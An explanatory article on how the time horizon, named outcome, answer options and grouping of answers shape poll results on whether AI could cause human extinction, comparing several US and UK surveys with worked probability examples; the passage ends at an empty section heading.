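# How the time horizon and the named outcome change poll answers about AI and human extinction

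## What does a poll question about AI and human extinction consist of?

Pollsters in the United States and Britain ask the public whether artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity. The polling company YouGov asked this in April 2023, shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing some AI systems. Universities, magazines and research groups have since asked their own questions.

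When YouGov (2025) asked Americans to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, 16% picked robots or AI. About a year later, in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Americans may well have grown more worried in between, but the two pollsters also asked for different things. To tell how much of the gap comes from opinion and how much from wording, readers need to know what such a question consists of.

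### The parts of one question

A good example is the question in YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), which YouGov asked 20,810 US adults on 3 April 2023 and has repeated since. The question has four parts that a pollster could have chosen differently.

| Part | YouGov's choice | Other possible choices |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | "How concerned, if at all, are you" | How likely is it? |
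| Named outcome | "the end of the human race on Earth" | A threat to human survival; a catastrophe |
| Time horizon | None | The next 10 years; by 2100 |
| Answer options | Very, somewhat, not very or not at all concerned; not sure | A percentage; a list of causes to pick from |

The judgement is what respondents have to report. YouGov's is a concern question, so respondents report how worried they are about the outcome. In a likelihood question, they report how probable they think the outcome is, either in words ("somewhat likely") or as a percentage. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a likelihood question on whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI. The two kinds are easy to confuse, partly because people can interpret a concern question in several ways. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group that ran its own poll in the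 same month as YouGov, listed three readings of the YouGov question: how probable the outcome is, how bad it would be if it happened, and how anxious the respondent feels. Someone who thinks AI extinction would be terrible but is nearly impossible could honestly answer "very concerned" on the second reading. Rethink Priorities therefore asked about daily worry and likelihood separately.

The named outcome is the harm as the question words it. "The end of the human race" leaves nobody alive, at least on Earth. Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" This is easier to say yes to, because humanity may survive the threat and because "could potentially" is a much weaker claim than YouGov's "will cause". Someone confident that humans would win a struggle with AI can be concerned about the threat without being concerned about the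 end of the human race.

The time horizon is the period within which the outcome would happen. A dated question sets a limit, such as the next ten years. YouGov's question sets no limit, so it is undated, as are questions that say only "eventually" or "one day". Rethink Priorities noted that without a limit respondents may have the very distant future in mind, and it used limits of 10 and 50 years in its own poll. If two people give the same answer to an undated question, one may be thinking of 2030 and the other of the year 5000, and nobody can tell from their answers.

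The answer options affect the results. In YouGov's 2025 poll, the 16% who chose AI could pick up to three causes from a list, so the figure leaves out respondents who think AI extinction quite likely but put three other causes ahead of it. Rethink Priorities allowed only one choice, from a different list, and 4% chose AI. Such lists measure how AI ranks among dangers, and a respondent can rank AI low while still thinking it likely to cause extinction. Offering a middle option also changes the results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys on general attitudes to AI and observed that many people choose a middle answer if they can, as 37% did when the Pew Research Center asked whether they were more concerned or more excited.

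Pollsters also choose how to name the cause. In early 2026, YouGov asked about the end of the human race but named "a technology" as the cause instead of AI.

### How a headline share comes about

Nearly all reports lead with a headline share, which is the sum of several answer categories, rather than the full set of answers. Quinnipiac's 73% combines the 38% who were very concerned with the 35% who were somewhat concerned. The headline would have been the same if 10% had been very concerned and 63% somewhat concerned.

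For its question on "a technology", YouGov reports 14% very concerned, 26% somewhat concerned and 41% for the two together. The extra point comes from rounding, since 14.4 and 26.3 round down to 14 and 26, while their sum, 40.7, rounds up to 41.

Which answers the pollster groups together matters more. YouGov usually adds the top two of four categories. Rethink Priorities reported those who thought extinction "moderately likely or more", which leaves out everyone who answered "slightly likely". It is unclear whether "moderately likely" on one scale means the same to people as "somewhat likely" on another. Including or excluding undecided people also changes the result. When YouGov (2026) repeated its concern question in spring 2026, 45% were very or somewhat concerned and 18% were not sure. Excluding those who were unsure raises the concerned share to a majority of about 54%.

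To avoid this problem, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) advise looking at all the answer categories in their review of the field, *What Does the Public Think About AI?*. They give the example of a survey of British adults in which 28% said that AI had more risks than benefits, 14% said it had more benefits, and 43% said the two were equal. The 28% alone suggests little pessimism, and comparing it only with the 14% suggests two pessimists for every optimist, but both readings leave out the largest group. Some pollsters make it easy to check all the categories. For example, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) prints combined figures in columns beside the individual answers.

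A headline can also report a different judgement from the one respondents were asked for. Roser writes of the Quinnipiac result that 73% of Americans believe there is a risk to humanity's survival, but Quinnipiac had asked how concerned they were. The inference is natural, since few people worry about what they think is impossible, but it doesn't show how large they think the risk is.

### The ordering rule

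Likelihood answers have to respect a piece of logic that holds whatever one believes about AI. If humanity is extinct by 2036, it is also extinct by 2126. Every future that makes the first statement true makes the second true as well, so the first cannot be the more probable:

P(extinct by 2126) = P(extinct by 2036) + P(extinction between 2036 and 2126)

The last term cannot be negative, so an outcome cannot be less probable over a longer period than over a shorter period inside it. A respondent who gives 3% for extinction in the years to 2036 and 7% for extinction in the ninety years after that must give 10% for the whole period. Similarly, a broader outcome cannot be less probable than a narrower one it includes. If a pollster defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity, extinction is one kind of catastrophe and cannot be more probable than catastrophe in general.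 Together, these two constraints are the ordering rule. The second applies only when the broader outcome does include the narrower one. If a pollster leaves "catastrophe" undefined, some respondents will take it to mean a disaster with survivors, which excludes extinction.

The rule applies to probabilities, but most polls report the share of people who answered "likely". To apply the rule to these shares, we can assume that each respondent calls an outcome "likely" if they think its probability is above a certain cut-off, and that they use the same cut-off for both questions. Here are four invented respondents.

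| Respondent | Chance by 2036 | Chance by 2126 | Cut-off | "Likely" by 2036? | "Likely" by 2126? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 5% | 20% | No | No |
| B | 5% | 30% | 20% | No | Yes |
| C | 25% | 40% | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| D | 11% | 12% | 10% | Yes | Yes |

Half of them answer "likely" for 2036 and three quarters for 2126. The share for the later date cannot be lower, because each person's probability for 2126 is at least as high as their probability for 2036. Anyone whose probability for 2036 is above their cut-off therefore answers "likely" for both dates, and a few others may answer "likely" only for 2126. The cut-offs may differ from person to person, as D's does, as long as each person uses the same one for both dates.

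That last assumption is the weak one. B might call extinction "likely" at a one-in-twenty chance within a decade, but only at better than even odds within a century. B could then answer "likely" for 2036 and "not likely" for 2126 even though B's probabilities are consistent. A respondent could also have a view about the next ten years and answer "not sure" about the next hundred. So inconsistent beliefs are only one possible explanation when a larger share of respondents answer "likely" for the nearer date. Questions that ask for a percentage avoid the cut-off, and if every respondent is consistent, both the average and the median must follow the rule.

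Shares in the right order also don't prove that individuals are consistent. If 10 people in 100 say "likely" only for the nearer date and 30 say it only for the later one, the share still rises by 20 points, which hides the 10 people's inconsistent answers.

Answers to questions about concern need not follow the rule that a longer period gets an answer at least as high as a shorter one. They would if concern meant expected harm, the probability of the outcome times its badness, because a longer period contains all the harm of a shorter one. But the word "concerned" doesn't imply that calculation. An outcome can worry people because it is close, because they can picture it, or because their children would live through it. A nearer date may therefore raise concern by making extinction feel close, even though it lowers the probability.

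In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, of 1,000 US adult citizens, 43% were at least somewhat concerned about the human race ending from any cause, and 66% about nuclear weapons ending it. YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging a specific event more probable than a general one that includes it. The label fits badly because respondents reported worry, not probability, and it is not an error to find nuclear war more frightening than an end of humanity with no stated cause. The general question also came first, before YouGov had named any cause. Similarly, 41% were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, no more than were concerned about AI in a separate poll a month later, even though AI is a technology.

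### What a comparison can prove

There are three ways to compare poll answers to see whether the date or the outcome changes them, and some are much better than others.

The most common and weakest way to study the effect of wording is to compare separate polls. Quinnipiac's 73% is 28 points above the 45% that YouGov found six months earlier, but the gap can't be credited to the words "threaten human survival" alone because the polls differed in other ways. Quinnipiac calls randomly generated telephone numbers, while YouGov uses an opt-in online panel. Roser leaves such panels out of his comparison because they can give badly wrong results. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, against 3% in a Pew survey with a random sample. YouGov also offered "not sure", which 18% chose, while only 2% in Quinnipiac's poll fell outside the four degrees of concern. Opinion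 also changes over time. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals with this concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026.

Agreement between polls is no easier to interpret. In its second poll of April 2023, YouGov dropped a question about AI surpassing human intelligence, moved the question about a pause later, listed AI with eight other dangers, and let respondents say that AI could not possibly end humanity. The headline share on AI stayed at 46%. The changes may have had no effect, or their effects may have cancelled out.

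It is better to ask the same people two questions, because the sample, the week and the news are then identical and the researcher can compare each person's answers. In that second poll, 70% thought it at least somewhat likely that nuclear weapons would wipe out humanity, with no date given, and 51% thought it at least somewhat likely that humanity would end within 1,000 years from any cause. So at least 19% of respondents thought extinction by nuclear weapons likely but did not say the same of extinction within 1,000 years. Some of them may have been among the 19% who were unsure about the 1,000-year question, and a few may expect the nuclear war to come later than that. It seems more plausible that many never connected the two questions. The weakness of this method is that the first question can affect answers to the second. People asked about 10 years and then about 50 will notice the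 change, and may raise their answer because a higher one seems called for.

In a split-sample experiment, the pollster randomly assigns each respondent one version of the question, so the groups differ only by chance in everything except the wording. Any difference in answers beyond chance must come from the wording. Because nobody answers more than one version, the experiment cannot show which individuals would answer inconsistently.

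A poll reaches only a sample, so its percentages will differ somewhat by chance from those of the whole population. The margin of error is how large this difference should be at most in 95 samples out of 100. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), the margin of error was 3.5 percentage points either way for all 1,330 respondents, but about 5 points for each half of them.

YouGov ran a split-sample experiment in the same second poll, though on the proposed pause in AI development and not on extinction. It gave each random third of respondents a different wording. Support for a pause was 57% with a bare question, 61% when respondents first read about the technology leaders' letter and the fears expressed in it, and 60% when they also read the critics' reply. With groups of that size, differences of 3 or 4 points are well within chance. YouGov had also used the version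 with the letter alone in its first poll, about a week earlier, when support was 69%. Support under that wording therefore differed by 8 points between the two polls, twice the largest gap between the three wordings.

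## How do answers change between ten years, fifty years and longer?

The most direct evidence on how the time horizon changes answers about AI extinction comes from a Rethink Priorities survey of US adults in April 2023. Respondents were asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction within the next 10 years and within the next 50, with the cause and outcome kept the same. An estimated 9% thought it at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. AI has changed a great deal since then, so the figures are out of date as a measure of what Americans believe, but they are still useful for seeing how a longer period changes answers.

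### Ten and fifty years

*US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports the poll in full. Its 2,523 respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 2,444 of them finished the survey and passed its attention checks. Because Prolific users aren't typical of the country, Elsey and Moss estimated how answers varied with characteristics such as age, sex, education, income and party, then applied those estimates to the actual mix of such groups in the US population. The 9% and the 22% are therefore estimates for all US adults, not raw percentages of respondents.

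For both periods, the most common answer was "not at all likely", and a majority of adults chose either that or "slightly likely". Extinction caused by AI seemed at least moderately likely to 9% of adults within 10 years and to 22% within 50. That is a clear difference, since the margin of error on the 9% reaches only just above 10%.

The same people seem to have answered both questions. Elsey and Moss describe giving respondents two versions, and they correlated the poll's AI answers with one another, which requires answers from the same people. If the same people did answer both, at least 13 adults in 100 gave a higher answer for 50 years than for 10. The true number is probably larger, because some people likely moved from "not at all" to "slightly", and neither headline share includes them.

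Elsey and Moss also checked whether people were hiding their views about the next ten years. They asked respondents to guess what share of the population thought extinction caused by AI was at least moderately likely in that time, because people afraid of sounding unhinged may still be honest about what they think others believe. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, while only 9% gave that answer themselves. Elsey and Moss could not tell whether respondents had held back a little or had overestimated how many others expected extinction.

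If people find it more embarrassing to predict extinction within 10 years than within 50, holding back would make the rise between the two look larger than it is. For example, if honest answers would put the ten-year share at 13% and the fifty-year share is accurate, the true rise is 9 points instead of 13.

### A century and a millennium

In its second poll of April 2023, YouGov asked about the end of the human race within the next 10, 100, 1,000 and one million years. The questions covered any cause, so the answers are not estimates of AI risk. YouGov's article on the poll gives the results for 10 and 1,000 years.

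| End of the human race, any cause | Next 10 years | Next 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat likely | 18% | 51% |
| Not sure | 16% | 19% |
| Everyone else | 66% | 30% |

The "not sure" share was only 3 points higher for the next thousand years than for the next ten. Nearly all of the net movement was from thinking the end of humanity unlikely to thinking it likely. Excluding the unsure raises the share who thought it likely to about 21% for ten years and 63% for a thousand, but the second figure is still roughly three times the first.

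Age made more difference over the short period. Among adults under 30, 30% thought humanity at least somewhat likely to end within a decade, compared with 13% of people aged 65 and over. YouGov reports that such differences narrow over longer periods, so older and younger Americans seem to disagree less about whether humanity will end than about whether it will end soon. Elsey and Moss also found that older respondents were less inclined to see AI extinction as at all likely.

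For AI over a century, there are two polls by the British research company Public First, both from March 2023. Dupont, Wride and Ali (2023), in *What does the public think about AI? UK*, asked 2,000 British adults to put a probability on advanced AI causing human extinction within a century. About half of them chose a figure below 1 in 100, while 21% chose 10% or more. Dupont, Wride and colleagues (2023), in the US edition, asked 2,052 Americans the same thing. Again around half answered below 1 in 100, and 19% answered 10% or more. (The US text describes that 19% as "just over a quarter", so either the number or the description is wrong.)

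Public First also asked about fifty years, but with a different outcome. In Britain 20% of respondents, and in the United States 28%, saw a real risk that AI could cause a breakdown in human civilisation within that time. The American figures of 28% for fifty years and 19% for a hundred don't show that the shorter period frightens people more, because the questions measured different things. People could survive a breakdown in civilisation, and seeing "a real risk" of something is not the same as giving it a probability of at least 10%.

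### What a constant risk adds up to

How much should an answer rise when the period gets longer? The simplest case is a risk that stays the same in every decade. Suppose the chance of extinction is 2% per decade. The chance of surviving one decade is then 98%, and humanity survives fifty years only if it survives five decades in a row:

P(extinct within 50 years) = 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

P(extinct within 100 years) = 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18.3%

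The fifty-year result is slightly less than five times 2% because each decade's risk counts only if humanity has survived until then. The difference is tiny when the risk is small and grows as the risk rises.

| Period | 0.1% per decade | 2% per decade | 10% per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |
| 50 years | 0.5% | 9.6% | 41% |
| 100 years | 1.0% | 18.3% | 65% |
| 1,000 years | 9.5% | 86.7% | over 99.9% |

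The same formula doesn't apply to the poll results, because the 9% is not a risk. If it were a risk per decade, the risk over fifty years would be 1 − 0.91⁵, or about 38%. Rethink Priorities found 22%, which would then suggest that Americans raised their answers by less than half of what they should have.

That calculation is wrong because the 9% is a share of people, not a probability of extinction. Someone who thinks the risk is 25% counts the same toward that share as someone who thinks it is 90%, and someone who thinks it is 5% may not be counted at all.

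The share of people who answer "moderately likely" for ten years does little to determine the share who do so for fifty, as three invented groups of 100 people show. Everyone in these groups believes the risk is constant over time, calculates perfectly, and answers "moderately likely" when the probability is 20% or more.

| Group | Risk per decade that members believe in | "Moderately likely" within 10 years | "Moderately likely" within 50 years |
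|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 people say 25%, 91 say 1% | 9 | 9 |
| B | 9 say 25%, 13 say 5%, 78 say 1% | 9 | 22 |
| C | 9 say 25%, 91 say 5% | 9 | 100 |

A risk of 5% per decade comes to about 23% over fifty years, which just passes the cut-off, while a risk of 1% per decade comes to about 5%, which doesn't. With this cut-off, the rise depends entirely on how many people put the risk between about 4.4% and 20% per decade, so the share can stay at 9% or rise to 100% without anyone making a mistake. Group B happens to reproduce the Rethink Priorities result, but many other groups would too, including groups whose members make arithmetic mistakes.

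### Why the risk from AI may not be constant

A constant risk is a reasonable first guess for something like asteroid impacts, whose frequency changes little from one century to the next, but a much worse one for AI. Someone may think that today's systems are too weak to kill everyone but that those of the 2040s won't be. Suppose this person puts the risk at 0.1% for the first decade and 5% for each of the next four. The total over fifty years is 18.6%, or 186 times the ten-year figure.

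Someone else may think that the dangerous time is when AI first overtakes people, and that humanity will be fairly safe if it gets through. If they put the risk at 10% for the first decade and 1% for each of the next four, their fifty-year total is 13.5%, only slightly more than the ten-year figure. Both people's estimates are consistent and defensible, so even if a pollster had asked for percentages, a small rise between 10 and 50 years would not by itself show that people were ignoring the date.

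People's answers should therefore depend on when they expect powerful AI. British respondents to a Public First poll expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at a human level, to arrive on average between 2030 and 2039. A ten-year limit set in 2023 would end in 2033, which for many of them was either before AGI would arrive or soon after. That is a good reason to give a low answer for ten years and a higher one for fifty.

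The belief that AI would come too late explains the American results less well. Public First's US respondents on average expected AGI between 2023 and 2029, and 28% thought it already existed. If Rethink Priorities' respondents had similar expectations a month later, most of those who gave low ten-year answers can't have done so for that reason. They may have expected a long delay between AGI and any disaster, or no disaster at all.

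### Do answers rise enough?

Nobody can tell from these polls whether people raise their answers as much as they should when the time horizon is longer, but there are ordinary reasons why many answers should hardly change.

Around half of Public First's respondents put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a century below 1%. If the risk is constant over time, that means less than about 0.1% for ten years and 0.5% for fifty. Most people would call both "not at all likely", so a scale made of words can't show the fivefold increase, however carefully respondents have thought about it.

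Others think the outcome is impossible, so a longer period should not change their answer. In YouGov's second poll, 10% said it was impossible for AI to end the human race. Public First found something similar when it asked workers whether an AI could do their job better than them. In Britain 40% expected this within a decade, and in the United States 45% did. The shares changed only moderately when Public First extended the period to the distant future. Public First concluded that many sceptics think their job cannot be automated. That reading is plausible, and it would mean that these workers are not neglecting time.

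There is also some reason to suspect that people do treat long periods too much alike. About a fifth of Americans gave AI extinction at least a 10% chance over a hundred years in Public First's poll, and about a fifth called it at least moderately likely over fifty years in Rethink Priorities' poll. At a constant risk, 10% over a century is only about 5% over fifty years. If these were the same kind of people, either they call a 5% chance "moderately likely", or they would have given much the same answer for both periods. But the polls used different samples and answer options, and a respondent who expects most of the danger within fifty years should give nearly the same answer for both periods. The comparison is a reason to run a proper test, but it is only weak evidence that people make this mistake.

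For a proper test, a pollster would need percentages for both periods, and also each respondent's view of when the danger is greatest.

### Asking about both periods together

Rethink Priorities' respondents could also see that the date had changed, which may have prompted some of them to raise their answers. A person who had called extinction within 10 years "slightly likely" had to move only one step up the scale, to "moderately likely", to join the 22%. The entire 13-point rise could have come from people who moved one step.

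The effect could also go the other way. People may stay close to their first answer, particularly if they have little idea what the true one is. Someone who would have said "moderately likely" to the fifty-year question alone might then say "slightly likely" after answering "not at all" for ten years. YouGov asked about four periods, and respondents who know that a question about a million years is coming may save their highest answers for it and give lower ones for the next decade. So it isn't obvious whether asking about several periods makes the rise look larger or smaller than it would if each person saw only one.

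Asking about both periods together probably makes answers more orderly. Few people will say in consecutive answers that extinction is likely within 10 years and unlikely within 50. Both polls found a higher share for the longer period, as the ordering rule requires, but their respondents could compare the two periods. People asked about only one date can't make that comparison, and news reports usually quote polls that ask about only one. A split-sample experiment, in which each respondent is asked about a single period, would avoid the problem, as would randomising the order of the questions and analysing only the first answer.

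### What has changed since 2023

Most recent polls have not compared time periods. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked for the most likely causes of human extinction without giving a time frame. Two months later, YouGov interviewed 1,770 adults for Yahoo, and Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* reported the results with no time frame except "one day". In 2026, Jain reported the share of voters who thought AI extinction likely, and Quinnipiac University Poll asked about a threat to human survival, but neither report gives a time frame. The headline figure in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) also has no time frame. Rethink Priorities' results from April 2023 are therefore still the latest known comparison of two periods for AI extinction.

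Ten-year estimates have entered public debate. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. The article also quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% without a period, so readers can't compare it with Hubinger's. A respondent who had read about Hubinger's estimate might well give a higher ten-year answer than they would have in 2023. But someone who fully agreed with Hubinger could call a chance of just over 10% "slightly likely", and Rethink Priorities would not have counted that person among its 9%.

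Repeating the 2023 questions word for word would raise another difficulty, because "the next 10 years" now covers different years. In April 2023 the period ended in April 2033, and in December 2026 it ends in December 2036. Someone who has expected AI to end humanity in 2035 all along should have answered "not at all likely" in 2023 and "very likely" in 2026. A higher ten-year share today could therefore come from new fears or from old predictions that now fall inside the limit. A pollster could separate the two by asking half the respondents about the next 10 years and the other half about the period up to 2033.

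## What do people answer when the question gives no date?

Most recent pollsters have left the date out. Between October 2025 and September 2026, four of them asked Americans an undated question about AI and the end of humanity, and the headline shares ranged from 27% to 73%. The published margins of error are 2 or 3 points, so chance explains very little of that range.

### Four American polls

The earliest poll to give no date is Yahoo/YouGov (2025). It asked respondents how likely each of five predictions about AI was to "come true at some point in the future", and 53% called "AI will destroy humanity" very or somewhat likely. The lowest figure comes from The Argument, an American magazine. Jain, its director of political data, reports that 27% of registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI.

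The other two polls date from September 2026. The research company Public First ran one for Politico, in which 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune. In the other, the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival.

| Poll | Field dates | Respondents | Question, in brief | Headline share | Unsure or no answer |
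|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 US adults, online | How likely is it that "AI will destroy humanity" at some point? | 53% very or somewhat likely | Not an option |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | How likely is human extinction because of AI? | 27% likely | Not reported |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults, online | How big is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 63% moderate or higher | 15% |
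| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September 2026 | US adults, by telephone | How concerned are you that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival"? | 73% very or somewhat concerned | 2% |

The gap between 53% and 27% is the hardest to explain, because both pollsters asked how likely the outcome was. Growing alarm would have made the later share higher, but the 27% came seven months after the 53%. The Argument's exclusion of people who aren't registered to vote can't account for the gap either. If a third of American adults are unregistered, and every one of them thought AI was likely to end humanity, adding them to The Argument's voters would bring the total to only about 51% (two thirds of 27%, plus 33%).

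That leaves the wording, the answer options and the way each pollster finds its respondents. "Destroy humanity" is a looser phrase than "go extinct". Jerry Hildenbrand, a columnist at Android Central, would have given mostly the same answers as the majority in the Yahoo/YouGov poll. He described the fall of humanity as society turning into a dystopia, probably without killer robots. People can survive a dystopia, so a respondent who thinks this way could call the destruction of humanity likely and extinction unlikely.

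Yahoo/YouGov's respondents also seem to have used "likely" generously. A majority called each of the five predictions likely, including some that fit together badly. For instance, 61% thought it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans can't control it. At least 24% must have called both likely, which is odd but not strictly contradictory. Some respondents may have agreed with whatever prediction they were shown, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence. Others may have used "somewhat likely" for anything with a real chance of happening, and a person can consistently think that two incompatible things each have a real chance.

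Respondents to the same survey were also asked whether AI would be mostly positive or mostly negative for humanity, and 47% chose "mostly negative". So at least 6% of respondents said AI was likely to destroy humanity but did not choose "mostly negative". Their answers make more sense if "somewhat likely" meant a risk they took seriously while expecting a better outcome.

The question about AI destroying humanity also had no "not sure" option, which can explain part of the gap between its 53% and The Argument's 27%, but probably not all of it. Yahoo/YouGov did offer that option on the question about AI's effect on humanity, and 13% chose it. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that on some AI questions the share who are unsure reaches the high teens or low twenties. If 15% had chosen "not sure" about AI destroying humanity, the 53% would have fallen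 to 45% if they came evenly from all four answers, or to 38% if they all came from "somewhat likely". Both figures are still well above 27%.

The Argument's poll also shows how little an undated "likely" may mean for a person's priorities. Only 6% of its voters listed AI among their two top issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but did not list it. That leaves about 2% who did both. Two out of 27 is roughly 7%, so voters who thought AI likely to end humanity were hardly more inclined than other voters to put AI among their top issues. (The figures are rounded, so the true number could be a few points either way.)

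Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives. That may be right, but the missing date allows a simpler explanation. A voter who expects AI to end humanity in 300 years has good reason to put the cost of living first. It would be much more surprising if a voter who expects it in ten years left AI out, but the answers don't show which voters hold which view. Because the list has only two places, someone could also rank AI third and still care about it a great deal.

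### Several headlines from one set of answers

In Politico's poll, the share of people who see a serious risk depends on which answers a pollster or journalist counts as serious. Of all respondents, 17% called the risk almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate and 15% very small, while 7% saw none. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, combines the last two groups as 22%. The remaining 15% presumably didn't know.

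| Answers counted | Share of all respondents | Share of those who rated the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 20% |
| Significant or higher | 37% | 44% |
| Moderate or higher | 63% | 74% |
| Any risk at all | 78% | 92% |

Every figure in the table accurately summarizes the same answers. The reports used the third row, which includes the 26% who answered "moderate", the middle of five options. Counting that answer as agreement can count people with no firm view as seeing a danger. A journalist who counted it the other way could have written, also accurately, that 63% of Americans do not think the risk is significant or higher, because 37% think it is.

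Journalists also reported the respondents' answers as emotions. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described the answers as fear, and Landymore's title described them as terror. Some of those respondents may well be terrified, but they had only rated the size of a risk.

How partisan the issue looks depends on which answers are counted. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of those who voted for Donald Trump. But according to Landymore, the "almost certain" answer was evenly split between the two groups, so the 10-point gap comes from the "significant" and "moderate" answers.

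Setting the full scales of three of the polls side by side makes them look less contradictory than their headlines.

| Poll | Strongest answer | Answers in between | Flat rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | 20% very likely | 34% somewhat likely, 32% not very likely | 14% not likely at all |
| Politico/Public First | 17% almost certain | 20% significant, 26% moderate, 15% very small | 7% no risk |
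| Quinnipiac | 38% very concerned | 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned | 11% not concerned at all |

In all three polls, between 7% and 14% of respondents rejected the idea outright. The strongest answer drew 17% and 20% in the two polls that asked about likelihood or risk, although "almost certain" is a much stronger claim than "very likely". Most of the other respondents chose answers in between, which can be counted with either side. Quinnipiac's strongest answer drew about twice as large a share, but that poll asked about concern, not likelihood.

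### "Will", "could" and "eventually"

Respondents judge whether something will happen when a question uses "will", but only whether it is possible when the question uses "could". A person who puts the chance at 1% can therefore sincerely agree that AI could destroy humanity. Adding "eventually" instead removes the deadline.

Both "eventually" and "could" make it easier to say yes. "Eventually" can raise the probability respondents have in mind, while "could" lowers the probability they need to agree. In an invented example, two respondents agree that AI "will" end humanity if they think the chance is above 50%, and that it "could" if they think the chance is above 1%. Ann thinks there is a 2% risk in every decade, forever. Ben thinks there is a 2% risk in the next decade and none after that. In this example, "eventually" means within 1,000 years.

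| Statement | Ann's probability | Ann | Ben's probability | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will end humanity within 10 years | 2% | Disagrees | 2% | Disagrees |
| AI could end humanity within 10 years | 2% | Agrees | 2% | Agrees |
| AI will eventually end humanity | 87% | Agrees | 2% | Disagrees |
| AI could eventually end humanity | 87% | Agrees | 2% | Agrees |

Ann and Ben both agree with the statement once it contains "could", so adding "eventually" changes neither answer. "Eventually" matters only when the statement says "will", and then only for people like Ann, who expect the danger to last. A pollster who uses both "could" and "eventually" gets the same answer from Ann, who thinks humanity is almost certainly doomed, and Ben, who thinks it will very probably be fine.

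Real poll questions often combine two hedging words, as in Quinnipiac's "could potentially threaten". That question also leaves open who would pose the threat. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Some of the 73% may therefore have been thinking of a war or a terrorist attack.

The top option on Politico's scale is similarly ambiguous. Landymore writes that 17% are "almost certain" that AI could wipe everyone out. These respondents might mean that extinction is almost certain to happen, or only that it is almost certainly *possible*, which they could believe while thinking it improbable. The first reading fits better with the other options, which all describe sizes of risk, but some respondents may have meant the second.

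A fifth undated question comes from Britain. YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026), a daily question from 10 September, asked whether "the possibility" of AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". The outcome is as strict as it could be, since "all human life" leaves no survivors, but the judgement is loose because a prospect can be realistic without being likely. Most people buying insurance would call a house fire a realistic prospect, though few expect one. Others may use "realistic" only for things they think will probably happen. Someone who sees a 5% chance has to decide whether that counts as realistic, and we can't tell from the result how they decided. An answer of "realistic" is therefore closer to Politico's "any risk at all" than to The Argument's "likely", but it isn't equivalent to either.

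Journalists often swap these words when they report results. According to Jain's headline, a quarter of voters think AI "could" end humanity, but those voters had called extinction likely, which is a stronger claim. The Express Tribune describes a risk of AI "eventually" destroying humanity in one sentence and leaves out "eventually" in the next.

### Which period do people have in mind?

Few respondents probably take "at some point in the future" to include the next million years. But none of these pollsters reports asking people what period they had in mind, so there is no direct evidence on whether respondents were thinking of their own lifetimes, their grandchildren's or no period at all.

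The time horizon a respondent assumes can change the answer completely. Someone who believes the risk of extinction is a constant 5% per decade should put the chance of it at 5% over ten years, 23% over fifty, 40% over a hundred and more than 99% over a thousand. That person could honestly answer "not likely at all", "not very likely", "somewhat likely" or "very likely" to the same undated question. Undated questions are least informative about people who believe in a small, long-lasting risk.

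Other polls provide only weak evidence. Yahoo/YouGov's 53% is far above the 22% of Americans who, in Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, thought AI extinction at least moderately likely within fifty years. We can't be confident that the 31-point gap comes from people thinking of later centuries, because the polls also named different outcomes, used different answer scales and were separated by two and a half years of AI progress. Any of these differences could have produced much of the gap. Some people may not think of a period at all, which would help explain why more of YouGov's April 2023 respondents said nuclear weapons were likely to wipe out humanity than said humanity was likely to end within 1,000 years.

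People who follow AI closely often leave out the time period too. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, lists the probabilities that five well-known figures give for AI destroying humanity, from "above 0%" for Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to above 95% for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. None of the five probabilities has a date. Shendruk objects that such numbers are hunches with no data behind them, which is just as true of the public's answers. But nobody can compare two hunches without knowing the period each one covers. Shendruk also quotes Evan Hubinger's ten-year estimate, then a few lines later restates it as a chance of destruction by 2030, which shortens ten years to about four. If a writer examining the number can lose track of the period, respondents who heard it once on the news probably can too.

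### What changed in September 2026

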